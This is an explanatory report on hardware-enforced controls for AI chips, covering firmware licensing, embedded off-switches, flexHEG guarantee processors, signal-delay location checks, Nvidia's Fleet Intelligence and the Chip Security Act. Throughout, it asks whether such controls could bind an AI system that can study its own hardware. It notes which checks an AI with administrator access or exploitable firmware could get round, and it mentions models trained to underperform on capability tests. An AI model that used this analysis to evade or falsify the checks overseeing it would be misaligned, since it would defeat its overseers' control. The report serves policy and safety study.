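# Whether hardware-enforced controls can bind a system that can analyze its own hardware

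## What is a hardware-enforced control?

A hardware-enforced control is a rule about what a chip may do, enforced by circuits or signed low-level code rather than by ordinary software. Taking over a machine's software is therefore not enough to override the rule. Such controls are common in consumer goods. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorized applications. In recent years researchers have proposed similar controls for AI accelerators, the specialized chips on which companies train and run large AI models. Some want smuggled chips to stop working, others want to let states prove they are complying with a treaty, and a few want a way to pause AI development altogether.

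In many of these proposals, a company owns an accelerator that stops computing unless an outside party, such as a regulator, has recently signed a license. The license permits use for a limited time or up to a limited amount. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version in which the chip keeps a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on. The chip generates a random number, called a nonce, which the owner passes to the outside party. If that party agrees to further use, it signs a license for that nonce and sends it back, and the chip checks the signature and raises the counter. Every operation lowers the counter, and the chip halts at zero. An old license cannot be reused because it was signed for an old nonce. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one repeats any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁵.

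Engineers call this kind of control a dead-man switch because the chip stops unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. The authorizer can stop it by withholding that permission. A remote off button would fail when most needed because, as Petrie notes, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. A chip with a dead-man switch does not have to be online, because it can check a license locally and receive renewals by network or physical delivery, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out. Policy writers call the scheme offline licensing, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines as a limit on how much computation a chip can perform before it needs outside authorization.

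### From power-on to enforcement

A license can stop a chip only if several other parts have already done their jobs. Startup begins from the root of trust, the small part of a device that everything else relies on and nothing else checks. It might be a few instructions and a key fixed permanently in the silicon. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, says these components must be secure by design because the rest of the system trusts them. *Root of trust*, an entry in the Estonian security glossary AKIT, reproduces an international standard's requirement that the component always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

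The root of trust passes control to firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's own components. According to NIST, firmware is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. An accelerator usually has several separate pieces of firmware. Manufacturers can put a license check in firmware, which they can update on chips already sold, or in dedicated circuits, which take years to reach the market.

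Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware signed by an approved party, usually the manufacturer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) pairs it with rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a number in secure memory and rejects older versions. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall older signed firmware that lacks a later fix.

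Both secure boot and licensing depend on digital signatures. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Two operations use them:

- Sign(private key, message) gives a signature.
- Verify(public key, message, signature) gives "valid" or "invalid".

The scheme is secure if nobody without the private key can, in practice, produce a valid signature for a new message, even after studying the public key and any number of earlier signatures. This security depends on the belief that a certain computation is too hard to carry out, and Petrie advises combining several algorithms in case one fails or a quantum computer breaks it. The scheme suits a hardware control because the regulator can keep the private key far from the chip, which needs only the public key, and the public key doesn't have to be secret.

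Attestation reverses the roles, so that the chip signs and an outsider checks. The device computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the software it has loaded and signs a statement about it with its own private key, so that a remote party can learn what is running before trusting the machine. The root of trust typically holds the long-term secrets for this, according to the glossary in the National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025). A chip that attests must therefore contain a secret, which a chip that only checks licenses does not need, and someone who extracted that secret could sign false statements. Attestation also does not prevent anything by itself. Petrie and Aarne observe that it makes records of a computation hard to fake but leaves a developer free to run other software with no guarantees built in.

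In the last step, enforcement, the hardware acts on the decision. Petrie's chip halts. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes slowing the chip by restricting its fast internal memory, which cut performance by up to 80 percent in simulations of an Nvidia accelerator. The paper argues that a full stop also disables harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure, while a slowdown can be adjusted to the degree of suspicion. But a slowed system keeps computing, so someone still has to investigate in the extra time that throttling provides.

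### Three kinds of protective hardware

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security chip or firmware function that stores keys and records the code a computer loads at start-up. As each stage of start-up loads the next, the machine sends the TPM a hash of the new code, and the TPM combines this measurement with its stored value: new value = Hash(old value, new measurement). Malicious code that loads later cannot restore an earlier value to hide how it got in. Edge Infrastructure Review, a trade publication, reported in 2022 that NIST guidance recommends TPMs against threats like LoJax, a virus that can force an operator to rebuild or replace servers one by one. TPMs protect mainly against hostile software, which may belong to the machine's own user. CNAS notes that many video games rely on the TPM to prevent cheating.

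A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor designed to be closed even to the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current example that joins an Intel processor to Nvidia accelerators. The hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the host's operating system never possesses, detects tampering with that memory, and attests to the software inside. This shuts out the cloud company's own system software and its other customers. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, measured only the slowdown (about 1 to 3 percent when running a well-configured model) and assumed the hardware was secure. CNAS judged in 2024 that the enclaves on Nvidia's then-current H100 chips could not protect against someone with physical access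 to the chip. An enclave that contains the license check shields that rule from the operator, but putting an AI model in an enclave only shields the model from the operator and does nothing to restrain it.

An anti-tamper module protects against a person with tools by putting the sensitive parts inside a secure enclosure, a casing that shows, resists or reacts to attempts to open it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, in which the casing surrounds both the accelerator and a guarantee processor, a separate processor that monitors the accelerator and applies the agreed rules. Tampering would trigger the erasure of the device's secret keys and, optionally, blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne also describe enclosures that need no alarm to trigger erasure, because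 the key is generated from the casing's own electrical properties and damaging the casing destroys it.

These devices combine three defenses against tampering, which discussions of "tamper-proof" chips tend to blur. Prevention makes tampering fail. Detection lets it succeed but leaves a lasting sign, which is what "tamper-evident" means. Reaction, in a "tamper-responsive" device, senses the attempt and responds, for example by erasing keys. Detection is cheaper than reaction and often sufficient, but it works only if somebody inspects the device and can punish tampering. It therefore deters a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to go unnoticed, but not an overt one, which does not mind being noticed. Petrie and Aarne conclude that tamper evidence is enough to verify how an owner has used a chip, but that a binding promise about future use needs a casing that reacts to tampering.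 Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware generally, on the model of nuclear inspections.

An attacker can sometimes interfere with a device without opening it. A side channel is information that leaks from a device through physical or incidental effects of its operation. NIST's entry *side channel* mentions execution time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, and names cryptographic keys as a common target. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a circuit's physical conditions, such as its supply voltage, so that it makes an error. Designers defend against these attacks by making calculations take the same time whatever the secret, adding circuits that sense disturbances, and repeating important checks. Measuring power or disturbing voltage usually requires physical proximity,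 but timing attacks sometimes don't, since a program can measure how long other work on the same machine takes.

### Whom does a control bind?

A control binds a party if its decision holds whatever that party computes or does within the access it has. For example, a license check binds a party if nothing the party can do, including any calculation it could carry out in practice, makes the chip run without a valid license. A check that binds a customer renting the chip over the internet may not bind a company that physically has the chip. Calling a control "secure" therefore means little without a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what it can access, what resources it has and what it wants.

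A hardware-enforced control might bind the chip's owner or the AI system running on the chip. Most proposals aim at the owner. The main adversary Petrie considers is a well-funded group, perhaps with a secret billion-dollar budget, trying to unlock large numbers of chips. Petrie and Aarne work through four settings, and in each the adversary is a company, a state or a thief. The flexHEG proposal also addresses the loss of human control over AI, but it does so by letting states show one another that they are respecting limits, so the hardware restrains AI systems only by restraining their developers.

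The other party is the AI system running on the chip. Ma and colleagues argue that earlier proposals focus on people who should not have the chip and overlook an AI model that is already running on it with permission. Conventional computer security assumes that an accountable human is responsible for every program. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may act against the wishes of an honest user, and it needs broad permissions to be useful.

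The owner can open the casing, buy laboratory equipment and practice on spare chips. The AI system cannot physically handle the chip and can reach only what its operators have connected it to, which may still include the operating system and the network. A control may therefore bind one and not the other. In the flexHEG plan, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. If the owner sets them, the control does not bind the owner, though it might still bind the AI system. The two can also work together, since an owner may put an AI system to work on the chip and a person may act on an AI system's behalf. Ma and colleagues include this combination in their threat model, but they assume that neither party can alter the circuits on the chip and that no software can reach the throttle. Their description of the throttle as "non-bypassable" follows from those assumptions,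 which their simulations did not test.

### Ignorance, access and keys

A control can hold because the party it binds does not know how the control works, cannot reach the parts that matter, or lacks a key.

Hardware-enforced controls depend on attackers' ignorance more often than one might expect. Petrie and Aarne report that the makers of the most highly certified tamper-responsive devices publish little about their defenses, and that such secrecy is normal in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than they do in cryptography. This dependence can also be accidental. If firmware contains an undiscovered flaw, the control appears to rest on a barrier but holds only because nobody has looked hard enough to find the flaw.

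Casings, enclaves and circuits that software cannot reach work by denying access. A party may have a complete drawing of a circuit and still be unable to touch it. Licenses rely on a secret key. Someone who reads every transistor in Petrie's design will find the public key and the checking logic, but still cannot sign a license without the regulator's signing key. Keeping a key secret also depends on denying access to it. An attestation key sits inside the chip and is only as safe as the casing and circuits around it, and the regulator's signing key is only as safe as the regulator's premises.

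Analyzing the hardware removes only the system's ignorance of how the control works. By itself, analysis does not open a casing or reveal a key held elsewhere, although it may show that a barrier was never as complete as its designers believed. The flexHEG designers deliberately leave the whole design open to inspection so that rival states can trust it. The control must therefore rely entirely on access limits and keys. For any control on an AI system that can study its own hardware, the central question is how much of the control's strength depended on the system's ignorance, and whether the remaining access limits and keys are enough to bind it.

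## How would the proposed controls for AI chips work?

Researchers have worked out four main designs, each with a different mix of keys and access limits. The quickest to deploy adds a license check to the firmware of existing chips. A later design builds thousands of license checks into the chip's circuits. FlexHEG puts a separate processor between the accelerator and everything it communicates with. A location check estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to answer a message, and could supplement any of the other three.

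### Licensing in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed the simplest license check that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The regulator signs a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

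1. It looks for a license in its permanent memory. A usable license names this chip, has a higher serial number than any license the chip has already used, grants a sensible amount (a negative number fails) and has a valid signature from the regulator.
2. Without a usable license, the chip asks for one and does no other work.
3. With a usable license, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
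4. The meter goes down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Because the license names the chip, an owner can't use one license on thousands of chips, and the record of serial numbers prevents reuse. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so secure boot also prevents an owner from replacing the key.

Petrie chose clock cycles because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Every chip already counts its cycles, and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. A chip with several clocks can also compare them to detect tampering. But a cycle count doesn't show what the chip is computing. A licensed chip can run anything, so the regulator has to judge the owner's plans from the license application or by other means.

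The idea came from two think-tank papers published in January 2024, one of them by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that any licensing scheme needs a license, a meter and a throttling action, which is what the chip does when the license runs out. The meter could count energy, arithmetic operations, or data moved to memory or to other chips. The throttling action could restrict just one of these. For instance, a limit on traffic between chips would mainly affect large jobs, because work spread over many accelerators typically involves heavy traffic between them.

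The RAND paper also proposed a "fixed set", in which the manufacturer configures a group of chips to exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. This limits the size of the machine an owner can assemble, but not how long it runs. O'Gara and colleagues concede several weaknesses. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and they are hard to replace in a fixed group. Compromising a few devices might be enough to join several groups, whereas a license check has to be overcome on every chip. Developers are also getting better at training models over slow connections, which would weaken the limit even if nobody tampered with the hardware.

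The other January 2024 paper, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, puts more emphasis on keeping firmware current. A dedicated security module on each high-performance data-center chip would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need a current license. Owners would therefore have to install fixes for newly discovered flaws to keep using their chips. In Petrie's version, the regulator or manufacturer has to persuade them, perhaps by making updates a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. CNAS also wants owners to be able to prove claims about their work, such as how much computation a training run used, without revealing their data. The license is meant for owners who refuse to take part or who acquired their chips illegally.

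Existing chips may already support part of this. Nvidia's published description of the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip must also have protected permanent memory, since rollback protection depends on it, but could not determine how much of that memory was free. The amount matters because the safest way to record used licenses is to blow tiny single-use fuses, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year working life could accept a new license only every 18 days. The regulator would then have to issue longer licenses, so a chip would take longer to stop after the regulator refused to renew its license. For chips without such memory, Petrie proposes that the regulator sign a permission for a fresh nonce (a number used only once) at each start-up.

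Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. CNAS expected its hardened version to take leading firms between 18 months and four years. Physical security accounts for most of the difference. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only design is vulnerable to physical attack, but hopes that such attacks would be too expensive and unreliable to use on thousands of chips. CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers do not usually design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It therefore recommends starting with firmware licenses as an extra precaution on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, then adding tamper evidence and inspections, and only later aiming for fully tamper-proof chips.

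The firmware design also depends heavily on the manufacturer. Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can approve firmware that has no license check. Every release the manufacturer signs also has to be sound, because a flawed one remains usable on any chip whose rollback counter has not moved past it. Owners can also stockpile licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests that chips attest to having used their old licenses before they receive more.

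Physical attacks would mainly come from the chip's owner, but an AI system running on the chip might also exploit flaws in the firmware. The check would run alongside other proprietary code that few outsiders have examined. Petrie wants independent auditors to review the design and a bounty program to pay researchers who report flaws in it.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks through the accelerator, whereas a firmware check is a single check in one place. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Each block contains a random number generator, a circuit for checking signatures, the authorizer's public key in fixed wiring, and a counter for the usage allowance. It also contains a small circuit that the accelerator needs for ordinary work, such as part of an adder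 or a switch that routes data.

Each block runs the nonce, license and countdown routine separately. A controller on the chip collects the nonces for the owner to pass on and distributes the signed licenses that come back. When a block's counter reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, which makes the accelerator's results faulty. Because a block accepts only a license signed for its current nonce, the controller and the communication channel need little protection, and the blocks don't need a permanent record of old licenses.

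Unlike a kill signal, a dead-man switch still works if the owner blocks all communication. But it also stops the chips of law-abiding owners when a network fails, so Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie assumes two licenses a day for each block. Longer licenses make accidental shutdowns rarer, but they also delay deliberate ones, because an authorizer who decides to stop a dangerous system must wait until its current allowance runs out.

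Would thousands of blocks take up too much of the chip? A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

- 40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percent of the chip

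This figure is a share of the chip's transistors. It equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are packed as densely as everything else, and it omits the circuitry that carries nonces and licenses around the chip. Even if the share were several times larger, space would not be the main obstacle. Petrie expects more trouble from fitting the blocks into a layout that designers have already arranged for speed.

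The estimate that nonces will practically never repeat contains a slip, though a harmless one. Petrie counts past licenses by multiplying 1,000 blocks per chip, 1 million chips, two licenses a day and five years of 365 days, and gives the result as 36 trillion. The factors actually multiply to 3.65 trillion. There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is:

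- 3.65 × 10¹² ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶, or about 1 in 10²⁶

Petrie's printed figure of 1 in 10²⁵ would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number used in the area estimate. A stricter test is whether any two of the 36.5 trillion nonces issued over the five years would match, and the chance of that is still only about 1 in 500 billion. The conclusion holds with either count, provided the generators are really random.

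Because outsiders can't easily verify that a random number generator is sound, Petrie would give some blocks a permanent counter instead, which needs about 2,000 one-time bits for five years of daily licenses. Another variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and a valid license must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After about 100 licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret, and Petrie calculates that guessing the missing bits of a license would take about a year at one attempt per second. A mathematical breakthrough would not help an attacker against this block. But unlike the main design, the block contains a secret that someone might extract, so its security depends more on denying physical access.

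Like the firmware design, the embedded design measures use and can only allow or stop it. It also requires trust in whoever designs and manufactures the chip. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. The blocks could not protect chips already sold, and replacing those chips would take years. A fault in the blocks could disable legitimate work. Secretive data centers may also object to exporting the nonces, which Petrie estimates at roughly 10 kilobytes per round. That estimate fits a chip with about 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. Petrie did not build a block, so all these figures come from published circuit designs.

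In the main version of this design, the signing key is kept elsewhere, so an AI system that studied its own hardware would find little of use. But the design cannot restrict the system while an allowance remains.

### A processor that inspects the work

FlexHEG is an attempt to make rules about the computation itself. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, set two requirements. Bypassing the check, even by sophisticated tampering, should not be technically viable without permanently disabling the device, and the authorities should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. In their 2025 design, Petrie and Aarne relax the first requirement and accept a merely tamper-evident casing when the purpose is to verify past use.

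Their preferred arrangement places the guarantee processor at an "interlock", a point that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. There it can inspect the traffic or cut it off. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the rule-makers have less need to understand or trust a proprietary chip. It can also encrypt any data that leaves the casing. Before a group of accelerators starts a joint task, each guarantee processor obtains its approved partners' public keys and uses them to send those partners a temporary key. An accelerator without this key cannot read the data. The guarantee processors can therefore identify which accelerators are working together, and an outside authority could limit how many do so.

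The best place for the interlock is a compromise between limiting the computing power needed for encryption and getting reliable readings of the accelerator's memory. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighboring accelerators and 128 over its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, so encrypting these streams would need computing power equal to roughly 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the accelerator's own. They favor the network interface controller, which links an accelerator to the rest of the data center, because it already handles the slowest of these streams and another manufacturer can replace it. However, a processor there would have to read the accelerator's memory through other components, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify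 the readings.

Their most detailed example is a count of the total computation behind an AI model. No accelerator in a large cluster sees more than its own share of the work, and simply adding up totals would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations when there had been only 3,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed and attaches the whole log to the data it sends. The receiving interlock updates its own log, entry by entry:

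- count for accelerator *i* = the larger of (own count for *i*, received count for *i*)
- total computation = the sum of the counts for all accelerators

Even with a million accelerators the log would take up only about 30 megabytes. The harder problem is data from outside the cluster, which might contain the results of earlier, uncounted work. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's statement about where such data came from or a long delay before anyone could use it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.)

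Many rules would need to distinguish between kinds of work as well as amounts. One option is a classifier that recognizes forbidden work from power use, memory patterns and similar signs. It would be much easier to mislead once its workings were known, since an owner who doesn't mind being noticed could adjust a forbidden task until it passed. Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep the details from a state, and some agreements would require an open design anyway. They have more hope for a system in which developers declare the operations they intend to run. The guarantee processor would then recompute a random sample to check that the accelerator did what the developer declared. Checking one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator would take about 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power.

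FlexHEG also contains a dead-man switch. Each license would specify the oldest firmware version the authorities still accept, and the guarantee processor would block the accelerator if the license expired or the firmware was too old. An owner could put off a new rule only until the next renewal, perhaps three months away.

None of this binds an owner who can open the machine and remove the guarantee processor, so the design depends on its casing. The right response to tampering depends on what the casing protects. If the aim is to keep data secret, the device should erase its data and keys, and someone should find out that it has done so. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" message and that inspectors look into any that fall silent. If the aim is to enforce a rule, the response must permanently disable the accelerator before the owner can use it without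 the guarantee processor. They consider three ways to do this:

- Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Manufacturers could add these to existing designs fairly easily.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, which are connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could leave the chip unable to function. Designers would have to build them in from the start.
- Nanothermite, a material that reacts with intense heat, could destroy critical components. This is the most experimental option.

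A battery would keep the sensors working when the owner cuts the power. Petrie and colleagues would keep the whole tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

A casing that destroys its contents is awkward to use with hardware that needs frequent repair. Petrie and Aarne cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. One casing around a whole rack would be quicker to develop than a casing for each chip, but something inside it would be more likely to fail, and a single breach would expose every accelerator in it. The casing must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

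Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device they cannot estimate. They expect built-in flexHEG hardware to take roughly 4 to 8 years to displace older accelerators, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. A version added to existing accelerators might take 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could eventually leave any agreement by producing them without flexHEG, and that the guarantee processor can enforce a distinction only if it shows up in the computation. A search for software vulnerabilities, for example, looks the same whether the person running it wants to fix them or exploit them.

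The choice of rule affects how well flexHEG would restrain an AI system. A limit on total computation doesn't depend on how the system behaves. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a device could test a model's capabilities during training and refuse to continue if they exceeded a threshold. That rule depends on the model performing as well as it can on the tests. They call it "a very difficult open problem" to make such tests reliable when a model may have been trained to underperform. A perfect casing would not solve this problem, because the device would still be measuring the model's behavior.

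### Locating a chip by signal delay

Export controls depend on where chips are, which neither a usage meter nor a signature can establish. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method that relies on the speed of signals. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs a reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance:

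- distance ≤ (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches a landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The chip must be inside a circle of that radius around the landmark, and with several landmarks, it must be in the area where their circles overlap.

An owner who deliberately slows the replies only makes the circles larger. If the measurements no longer rule out a forbidden country, the regulator can assume the chip is there. But this policy would also flag honest owners with congested connections, and O'Gara and colleagues list false alarms among the unsolved problems. Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route, so the limit set by the speed of light is often too loose to be useful, particularly near a border. Researchers get closer estimates by studying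 how delay relates to distance on ordinary routes. These estimates can be wrong in the owner's favor, because a private line or satellite link that is faster than the usual route makes a chip seem closer to the landmark than it is. The proposed remedy is to take many measurements from many landmarks, since it is hard to fake a consistent position for all of them. The landmarks also need protection, because an attacker who altered their clocks could falsify the results. Some protocols still give a correct answer when a certain percentage of landmarks have been compromised.

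Satellites might provide greater accuracy. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake, but newer services such as Europe's Galileo can authenticate theirs. Owners would have to install antennas, and each site might need a trusted clock. Unlike licensing, the delay method requires a live link, which is a drawback because many developers want to disconnect their most sensitive machines.

A location check restricts the use of a chip only if failing it has consequences. A regulator could refuse to renew the license of a chip that fails, or the chip could enforce the location rule itself. Petrie and colleagues envisage flexHEG devices that stop working unless they can show they are near a trusted landmark. In either case, the rule governs where the owner keeps the chip and doesn't limit the software running on it.

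The method also assumes that the owner cannot read the chip's private key. An owner who copied the key to another device could leave that device at the approved location and move the chip elsewhere. The landmarks would still receive valid signatures with plausible delays. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting these keys from the chips' owners as an open research question.

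## What has been built or required so far?

None of the license checks, embedded off-switches or guarantee processors described above has reached the market. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, does not sell a chip that needs a regulator's permission to run, but its chips contain several of the parts such a control would need. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that some overseas customers must use its software to verify where their chips are. Congress is considering a bill that would require location checks or similar measures for exported chips.

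### Nvidia's existing security features

Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 accelerator at the factory, and the chip's root of trust depends on them. Ansari, citing RAND's research, writes that secure boot then allows only signed firmware to run, and that an enclave in the machine's main processor can verify the accelerator's attestation reports. Owners of these chips are therefore already subject to one hardware-enforced control, though it doesn't limit what they compute or for how long.

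The H100 also has a rough version of the meter that a licensing scheme needs, in the form of built-in counters that track arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. RAND proposed extra logic that would compare these counts with a licensed maximum and cut the chip to 1 percent of normal performance when the license expired. Intel already sells a similar product for ordinary processors, Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features after purchase. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest way to meter use but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them.

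Nvidia calls its version of the secure enclave confidential computing. In the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it left data unencrypted on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators. Nvidia advertises protection for this data in its product literature for Hopper's successor, Blackwell. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not support work spread over several accelerators, which would make it useless for attesting to a large training run. That point comes from a 2025 paper by Petrie and colleagues and fits Hopper better than Blackwell. Intel now offers to attest to several Nvidia accelerators in one batch. In one version of this service, software on the customer's machine collects evidence from the processor's enclave and the accelerators. Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the accelerators' evidence to Nvidia's verification service.

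A regulator who relied on this evidence would have to trust both companies' chips and servers, and researchers have repeatedly broken processor enclaves. Intel's service also covers only the accelerators attached to one protected virtual machine, whereas the largest training runs use thousands of accelerators across many machines.

### Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI accelerators, will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Before that, Nvidia had required cloud providers in Southeast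 Asia to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Press accounts differ on what kind of control Fleet Intelligence is. Udinmwen (2026), in the TechRadar article *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, described it as "hardware-level location tracking". It is reporting software, as Nvidia's own description makes clear. In the December 2025 post introducing it, Nvidia described an optional service that customers install themselves and that cannot change how an accelerator operates. The post also stated that Nvidia's accelerators have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The November 2026 rule makes the software compulsory for some customers but doesn't give it the ability to shut down an accelerator.

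The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia explains that the customer installs an open-source program, called an agent, on each machine that hosts accelerators. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service readings such as temperature, power use and errors. It also checks the accelerators' firmware, either daily or on demand:

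1. The agent asks the accelerator for measurements of its current state.
2. The accelerator signs them with credentials that derive from Nvidia's root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's verification service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

Some of the evidence comes from the hardware, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. For Hopper chips, including the H100, it offers monitoring without attestation.

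The signature is also better evidence of a chip's identity than of its location. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that the software could estimate location from the signal delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now confirms that customers can use the tool to verify location, but its technical introduction to the service covers only monitoring and attestation. It is therefore unclear how well the location estimate would hold up against an operator trying to falsify it.

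Fleet Intelligence takes no action when a check fails. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, Nvidia could not use it to switch off accelerators that turned up in China. People have to impose any penalty, such as Nvidia refusing further sales or the US government prosecuting the smuggler. Nvidia also sends staff to customer sites to confirm that chips are still there. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive describes the software as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling but concedes that no company can stop it alone (Huang, 2026).

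In the terms used here, Fleet Intelligence may deter a covert adversary, but it does not bind anyone. Its agent is ordinary software, so its reports depend on whoever controls the host machine, whether the operator or an AI system with administrator rights. Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence to track equipment, and it does not restrict the models the equipment runs.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (Reuters, 2025). The act would require chipmakers to include technology that verifies a chip's location before they could export it. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the act, had told Reuters that year of plans for a bill that would also stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export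 controls.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is milder. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would have to choose among these options and impose a requirement within a year of the bill becoming law, using techniques that were feasible when it became law. The department could therefore satisfy the act without any change to the chips. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so an operator could have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

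The bill also avoided remote shutdown. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft it examined would forbid any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a feasibility study.

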